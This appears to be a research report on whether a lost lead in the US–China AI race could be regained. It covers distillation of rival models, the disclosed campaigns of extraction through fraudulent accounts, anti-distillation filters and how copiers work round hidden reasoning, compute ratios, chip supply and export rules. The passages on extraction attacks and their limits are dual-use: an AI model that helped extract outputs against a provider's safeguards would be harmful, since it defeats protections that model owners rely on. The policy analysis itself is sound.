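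The spillover isn't constant either. A leader can keep its best models private, which leaves followers less to copy, and Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that *s* falls if the follower neglects its own research. The model also leaves out sudden changes of method like the one Brezis and colleagues describe, which could make years of the leader's experience worthless.

Luck is missing too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include it in a model of two countries trying to build the same military technology. If the countries' performance levels are *k* and *j*, the first country wins with probability

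e^(*mk*)/(e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A country that leads by one unit wins 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 3, but only 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 0.2. They expect *m* to be high when the new technology is a refinement of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works. A six-month lead in AI would therefore be worth less if the next big advance depended on an idea that nobody has had yet.

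Finally, the model keeps each side's effort fixed, although the patent-race models show that effort can depend on the gap. A country that lost the lead might spend much more on AI. With *r* at 2, raising *a* from 15 to 23 would increase the largest gap from which it could recover from 8 points to 16. But investors might move their money to the new leader, which would lower *a* and reduce the largest recoverable gap.

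## How followers copy through distillation, open models and published methods

How quickly a former leader can regain the lead depends partly on how much of its rival's progress came from copying. An AI company can copy by training its model on a stronger model's answers, by working out the methods behind that model, or by starting from a model whose weights are public.

### Training on another model's answers

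In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. A company that wants its model to get better at repairing software might go through these steps:

1. Write thousands of repair tasks, or have a model write them.
2. Send the tasks to the teacher and save its answers. If the teacher also shows its reasoning, save that too.
3. Throw away the bad answers, such as repairs that fail a test.
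4. Adjust the student's weights until it tends to produce the teacher's answers. This is supervised fine-tuning.
5. Let the student try new tasks many times, and strengthen whatever led to a correct result. This is reinforcement learning.

The fourth step makes the fifth more efficient, because a student that solves 40 tasks in a hundred gives the training process 40 times as many successes to learn from as a student that solves one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that the teacher can clean the student's training data and grade attempts at tasks that are hard to mark, such as converting a large program into another language.

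The company at the frontier can't take the shortcut of distillation, because it has no stronger model to imitate. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils their models gets much of the benefit of that training without having to repeat it.

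Most distillation is routine, with AI companies distilling their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It is adversarial when a company copies someone else's model against the owner's terms of service. The American companies treat this as a breach of contract, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the United States Senate. An outsider is at a disadvantage to the owner because it sees only the model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, notes that the quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training.

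### What the student learns

The most useful public figures come from DeepSeek, which used its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher and versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, as the students. Epoch AI lists the Qwen2.5 versions' scores on AIME (a hard mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions written by experts).

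| Model | Weights used for each word | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only some of them at a time, and even the largest student is about a twentieth of that full size. Distillation helps such small models. Hindustan Times cites one whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

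How far a student model falls short of its teacher depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH, but it was 24 points behind on AIME and 22 behind on GPQA. The smallest student scored 34 per cent on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. None of the students matched R1 on any of the tests.

In Epoch AI's analysis, Anson Ho converts these scores into savings of compute. On MATH, distillation was equivalent to using at least a hundred times more pre-training compute, but on GPQA the gain was only several-fold. Ho is suspicious of such a large difference, so he looks at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so Ho treats that figure as an upper limit on the savings from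 distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold on compute across a broad range of abilities. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of them.

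DeepSeek's experiment was also easier than copying a rival, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could collect as much of its reasoning as it wanted. Ho also cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who argues that a model that can reason in many different settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. A copier therefore still has to build or buy training tasks and pay for the compute in the fifth step.

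### The campaigns that American companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

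In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot, both from May to July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu (Z.ai) in June and July. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which introduces the September findings, Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved its strongest class of models. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy one of these, Claude Fable, and gave up because the model's defences were harder to get past. Most of this copying was therefore from Claude models below Anthropic's best.

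These are one company's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check how it traced accounts to particular companies. But Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time as Anthropic's first report. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the FBI, issued an alert naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Part of that resemblance could come from the large amount of chatbot-written text now on the internet.

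The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies named in February had responded when it published. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. China's Commerce Ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

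The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, though CNAS says it would be larger "by orders of magnitude". The three companies' shares were also very unequal. If all exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax collected at least 120 billion tokens and DeepSeek at most 4 billion, less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

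A copier also doesn't train on everything it collects. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation uses a strong model to process and refine existing data, so many tokens yield only a few good ones. He calls the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed". Some exchanges in the September report also had another purpose. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers in place of Kimi's.

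### How many months distillation is worth

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk describes it in an essay on what slowing American AI would do to China. IFP starts from the finding that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

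Sixteenfold is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of compute is equivalent to 3.25 months. To cut the lead by 6.5 months, distillation must be equivalent to two doublings, or a fourfold gain in compute. That fits Ho's "several-fold", but so do other values. A twofold gain would leave a lead of almost ten months, and an eightfold gain would leave just over three.

The 13 months can be tested too. Let *R* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows in a year. If both sides know the same methods, the follower's lag in months is

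12 × ln *R* / ln *g*.

With *R* at 16, a lag of 13 months requires *g* to be about 13. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the same compute advantage would produce a lag of 21 months. If *g* is 13 but *R* is 10, the ratio that Ho uses for companies short of compute, the lag is 11 months. The formula also assumes that the follower already knows the leader's methods. A Chinese company that had to rediscover them would be more than 13 months behind.

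IFP's numbers leave a lead of 6.5 months, almost exactly what Epoch AI and others measure. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because distillation is not the only thing that shortens the lead. ChinaTalk's essay notes that followers can wait a few months and buy the same training tasks and datasets for far less than the leaders paid. It also adds two months to the measured lead because American companies hold models back before release. Adding those two months and IFP's 6.5 to a measured lead of seven would put China more than 15 months behind without copying, though the essay's summary gives 13 to 14.

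Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. His estimate gives some support to IFP's figure, but very few experiments exist and both estimates may rest on the same ones.

Others think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by an AI researcher, accepts that data from frontier models is excellent for getting a model to start reasoning, but argues that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that losing it would not stop or greatly slow the Chinese companies. This is compatible with IFP's estimate. If distillation is equivalent to a fixed fourfold increase in compute, a company that loses it falls from 6.5 to 13 months behind the leader, then stays there as long as its compute and methods improve as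 fast as the leader's. Distillation would then explain half of the distance Chinese companies have closed but very little of their yearly progress.

The opposite view is that Chinese companies could not do without distillation. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, says their rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and calls distillation essential to the rise of China's models. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not bother with distillation if it were not worth the cost. That is good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost, but buying a model's answers costs little compared with developing the model, so the benefit could be modest.

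CNAS also explains why nobody can directly measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars per run, and no outsider has the model or the data. Benchmarks don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because coding and science are easier to distil or because Chinese companies chose to work on them.

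### Copying the method

Ho thinks a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up by one of three routes. It could use distillation, invent better methods faster than the leaders do, or reproduce the methods they invent. He says each route must help the poorer company much more than the richer one, because a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold if both benefit equally.

He thinks invention fails the test. Richer companies have more compute for experiments, and they also gain more from some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The Transformer saves more compute in larger training runs.

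Followers have had more success reproducing other people's methods. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, and *Uncomfortably close* reports that DeepSeek and then Alibaba released reasoning models less than three months later, before Google did. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

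Copying the method was much quicker than matching the result, however. Chinese companies took seven months to match the full version of o1 on Epoch AI's index. Ho says one reason for such delays is that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leaders kept improving. He also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy what works.

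Sometimes the most valuable thing followers learn from a leader is that something can be done. Once one company succeeds, others know the effort is worthwhile and can invest more in it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives an extreme example, citing an unnamed source. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the people who went on to build DeepSeek were considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models.

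Some Chinese executives worry that copying will keep them in second place. Liang warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower". AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and that it would be difficult to surpass Claude that way. The Information, an American outlet, reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

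These worries match the limits Ho describes. He thinks distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably can't close it, and that none of the three routes is likely to put a company with so little compute in the lead. He doesn't rule that out, especially if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### Building on open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the expensive first stage of training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people in the Chinese industry, DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the other Chinese companies close much of the remaining gap by training it further. DeepSeek, in turn, used Alibaba's open models as students in its experiment with R1. One company's gains can therefore spread to all of them. According to CNAS, distillation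 has the same effect, because once one Chinese developer has copied an ability from an American model and published the result, the others can distil it from the Chinese model.

American companies can use these models too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that Western developers of open models are at a disadvantage because they cannot lawfully train on the answers of American frontier models, while Chinese developers do so anyway. Sequoia credits the Chinese companies with strong research of their own and thinks distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive stage of reaching the frontier.

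Copying affects whether the United States could regain a lost lead. If a Chinese company took first place with an open-weight model, American companies could download it, study it, and train their own models on as many of its answers as they could afford to generate. If the Chinese company kept the model closed, American companies would be in much the same position as Chinese companies are today.

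Companies change their minds about openness, so the present habits of Chinese companies do not reliably predict what they would do if they were ahead. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, Ho wrote, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, although it planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba had also shown signs of moving towards closed models. Baidu, by contrast, had given up its commitment to closed models after the success of R1.

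The Chinese companies have a financial reason to close their models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that it is very hard to earn money by giving models away, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Attempts to cut off the copiers

Distillation depends on access, which the owner of a closed model can restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that distillers were obtaining 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1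 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

Both results come from the companies' own measurements. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will hold. The protections also cost money and annoy honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, although it admits that a few of them are legitimate. Hindustan Times estimates that the company might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

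A 99 per cent cut could still leave enough data to be useful. By Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came to 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 14 to 38 billion, at least twice the amount DeepSeek used for R1's fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because Alibaba's exchanges may have been shorter and much of the text may not have been reasoning.

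Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some abilities better than others. For a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, the reasoning is nearly everything worth copying. But when a programmer uses Claude to repair a program, most of the tools that edit files and run tests are on the programmer's own computer, so Claude has to send each command there. Anthropic can hide why Claude chose a command but can't hide the command itself or the code Claude writes. As ChinaTalk explains, a copier can run tests to see which code works, train its model on the successful examples, and continue with reinforcement learning.

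Agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself, is also the ability copiers have wanted most. It was the focus of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, and ChinaTalk says Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks. ChinaTalk's author thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding. The countermeasures could therefore be least effective where copying has helped Chinese companies most.

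The first reports since the crackdown suggest that Chinese companies are having more difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an account in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning, and it estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. It adds that several leading Chinese companies deny owing their progress to distillation. Over the same period, the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. If the lag does grow, either measure could be the cause, or both.

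Even a complete cut-off would take time to show up in the measurements. If Chinese companies then progressed at half the American speed, the backward-looking lag would grow by half a month each month. A lag of 6.5 months would take 13 months, until late 2027, to reach the 13-month lag that IFP's estimate implies.

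## Inputs a follower cannot easily copy

A Chinese company that works out exactly how a rival trained its model still needs chips to train its own. Any number of companies can use the same algorithm at once, but a chip can train only one company's model at a time. Chip factories, memory, data centres and money are limited in the same way, and a follower can't get any of these by reading a paper or questioning a chatbot.

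### The size of the compute advantage

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, and IFP's distillation estimate uses the same ratio for the leading companies. The two claims differ because a country's total includes chips used to answer customers' questions or run online shops, and no single company controls all of it. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, give lower ratios for earlier years.

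| Comparison | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese AI compute, 2024 | 5 | AI Futures Project |
| American and Chinese AI compute, 2025 | 10 | Astral Codex Ten |
| American and Chinese AI compute, 2026 | 16 | 80,000 Hours |
| Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 against MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined | over 10 | Epoch AI |
| American and Chinese production of AI compute, 2026 | about 50 | 80,000 Hours |

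The ratio of American to Chinese compute may really have tripled in two years, since American companies have bought far more chips than Chinese ones, but the estimates use different counting methods. Anthropic cites a study that expects an 11-fold American advantage even after tighter controls, which is lower than the current figure from 80,000 Hours. The gap between individual companies may be larger. eWeek reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

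The gap in production is wider than the gap in compute because China relies on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in better chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in as much compute as 660,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. That is about a third of China's total, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

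American companies also have much more money to spend. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures leave out state money, and Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

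Electricity is the one input China has more of than the United States. China generates about twice as much, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it doesn't make up for a lack of chips.

### Why China can't yet make enough chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data. China has difficulty making both.

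Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets fine detail from older machines by printing each layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

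For now, a shortage of memory limits China's AI chip production more than a shortage of logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of logic dies a year for Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, if they made nothing else on their advanced lines. But China has far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American rules cut off the supply in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

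Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use slower, ordinary memory, about a third will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each with about seven times the computing power of Huawei's on average. In H100 units, Huawei's total is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

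The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, expects Huawei's AI chip production to equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, IFP puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of all American production.

China's memory makers are expanding quickly. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in usable memory would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its lead in computing power per unit of memory would rise from 2.7-fold to ninefold, so its lead in total computing power would fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Epoch AI finds that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

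Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of weaker chips into one system, and Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. But software has been a problem. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman find that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

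### The crackdown on rented chips

American export rules used to cover the sale of chips but not their rental. IFP estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. It requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese companies more compute than about 750 H100s, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than the limit allows. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, so a company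 can't stay under the limit by splitting its order. Exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, with exceptions for American companies. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

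Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The chip shortage that Tom's Hardware blames is probably not the only cause. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was a week old when Reuters reported this, so it can't explain much of the earlier delay.

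Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027. These forecasts are anonymous and assume a complete cut-off, which the licensing process may not produce. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

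Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly slow the updates released between flagship models, while limits on rented compute affect the large training runs that flagships need. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will appear in 2027.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

If a leader has 16 times as much compute as a follower and both double theirs every year, the follower needs four years to reach the leader's present level. If both quadruple theirs every year, it needs two. This is the formula that tested IFP's estimate, in which a compute ratio *R* and yearly growth *g* give a lag in years of

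ln *R* / ln *g*.

Two common round figures are fivefold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs and a threefold gain from better algorithms. If both sides have the better algorithms, *g* is the product of the two, 15.

| Yearly growth | Lag if *R* is 16 | Lag if *R* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fivefold, no better algorithms | 21 months | 12 months |
| Compute fivefold, algorithms threefold | 12 months | 7 months |
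| Compute twofold, algorithms threefold | 19 months | 11 months |

Two other estimates of *g* are below 15. IFP's figures imply 13, which is close, but Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies a *g* between three and ten.

Fivefold growth in compute may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers devote a rising share of all chips to them. Once that share stops rising, a follower behind by the same ratio will need more time to reach the leader's current compute.

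The lag depends on the ratio as much as on the growth rate. With a *g* of 15, a fivefold advantage gives a lag of seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. IFP's conclusion that distillation halved a 13-month lead therefore depends on the advantage being 16-fold. A fivefold advantage would account for the measured lag without any effect from distillation.

The formula also assumes that one developer controls all of each side's compute. If China pooled all of its AI compute in one project while the leading American company had a fifth of the American total, the compute ratio would be 3.2 instead of 16, and the lag would be five months instead of 12. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute and trails by three to six months through 2028.

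If the follower instead learned about each better algorithm six months late, its 12-month lag would grow by about two and a half months. Each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese compute would add about three months to the lag.

### What looser exports would do

Astral Codex Ten reports IFP's projections, made in 2025, of how much new compute each country would add in 2026. The last column, calculated for this report with a *g* of 15, shows the lag that would result if total compute, old and new, eventually reached the same ratio.

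| Scenario | American additions compared with China's | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 15 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times | 10 months |
| Sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China | about 2 times | 3 months |

IFP also had a scenario in which very large exports gave China more compute than the United States.

The American government loosened its export rules in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review, and limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Washington then approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. But according to 80,000 Hours, Beijing, wanting to protect the country's own chip industry, told Chinese AI companies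 to hold off on buying it.

Beijing's decision is relevant to the main argument against controls, that they speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The argument has some merit. Epoch AI notes that controls push more Chinese work onto Huawei's chips, which exposes faults that Huawei can then fix. Chan expects the performance gap to widen at first but thinks China could become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

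Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, began before the controls. Astral Codex Ten argues that China wants to make its own chips whatever the United States does, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports this. If China protects its chipmakers even when American chips are for sale, lifting the controls would take fewer customers from Huawei than opponents of the controls assume.

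The argument is also weaker for bans on lithography machines and HBM, which limit how much Huawei can make, than for a ban on finished chips, which sends customers to Huawei. As long as a memory shortage limits Huawei's output, extra customers can't raise it much. Their feedback on Huawei's software could still help, and extra demand will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and that strict controls on equipment and components could delay its independence until the late 2030s.

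### Where AI researchers work

Qian reports that Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later.

A few returnees can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both came back from the United States. The figure of 87 also covers only people who had already moved. Migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web's summary of Stanford's data. 80,000 Hours adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them stay there to work. The United States could therefore keep nearly all the Chinese researchers it has and still find it harder to recruit the next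 generation.

Qian says Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. That gap is much larger than the twofold difference Epoch AI found for junior researchers, perhaps because her figure includes senior staff. She adds that a shortage of compute also makes Chinese labs less attractive, because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas.

If experiments depend on compute, more researchers may not help much. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI multiplies the supply of excellent researchers by a thousand, and found that progress speeds up only 25-fold because compute runs short. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would matter little, but this doesn't quite follow from its own numbers. If the same proportional relationship held at smaller scales, four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast. That is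 a real advantage, but a 16-fold shortage of compute could easily cancel it out.

### What would outlast a lost lead

Of these advantages, the hold on chipmaking would best survive the loss of first place, because SMIC would still lack EUV machines even if China had the best AI models. China might use strong AI to speed up its chip research, but it would still have to build the machines and factories. Much of this advantage belongs to American allies, however, and it also depends on China not attacking or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced factories.

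The chips already in American data centres would also survive, but they lose value quickly. If Nvidia's output grows as Epoch AI expects, its 2026 output will be less than a quarter of its 2028 output. A company that stopped buying for two years would lose most of its advantage over rivals that kept buying. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) wrongly predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Its main argument was that even then the United States would have far more total compute, which it could use to run AI across its economy.

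Funding is a less secure advantage. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of their other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors who could move to whichever company has the best model. Researchers would probably also move to companies with more money and chips, though more slowly. Export controls depend on political decisions, and the US government loosened and then tightened them within 2026.

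An American company that lost first place before 2030 would therefore probably still have access to much more compute than its Chinese rival, provided it could keep paying for it. Once China can make advanced chips in large numbers, the United States could no longer count on that advantage.

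## Countries and companies that lost a lead, and which regained it

American chipmakers lost their lead to Japanese companies in the 1980s and had regained it by 1993. One case isn't enough to tell how often a lost lead is regained. The largest samples come from marketing research, which measures a lead by market share and has records going back a century.

### How long first place lasts

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to personal computers. They defined a market pioneer as the first company to sell a new kind of product, and searched hundreds of articles and books to find out what became of each pioneer. Where possible they used sources written while the market was young, because people tend to forget companies that later faded. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's as the most fabulous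 success among restaurant chains, though a reader today would think of McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis identified the pioneer in 36 categories. They compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the companies that had the largest market share when sales first grew quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand no longer on sale | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still first in the market | 11% | 53% |

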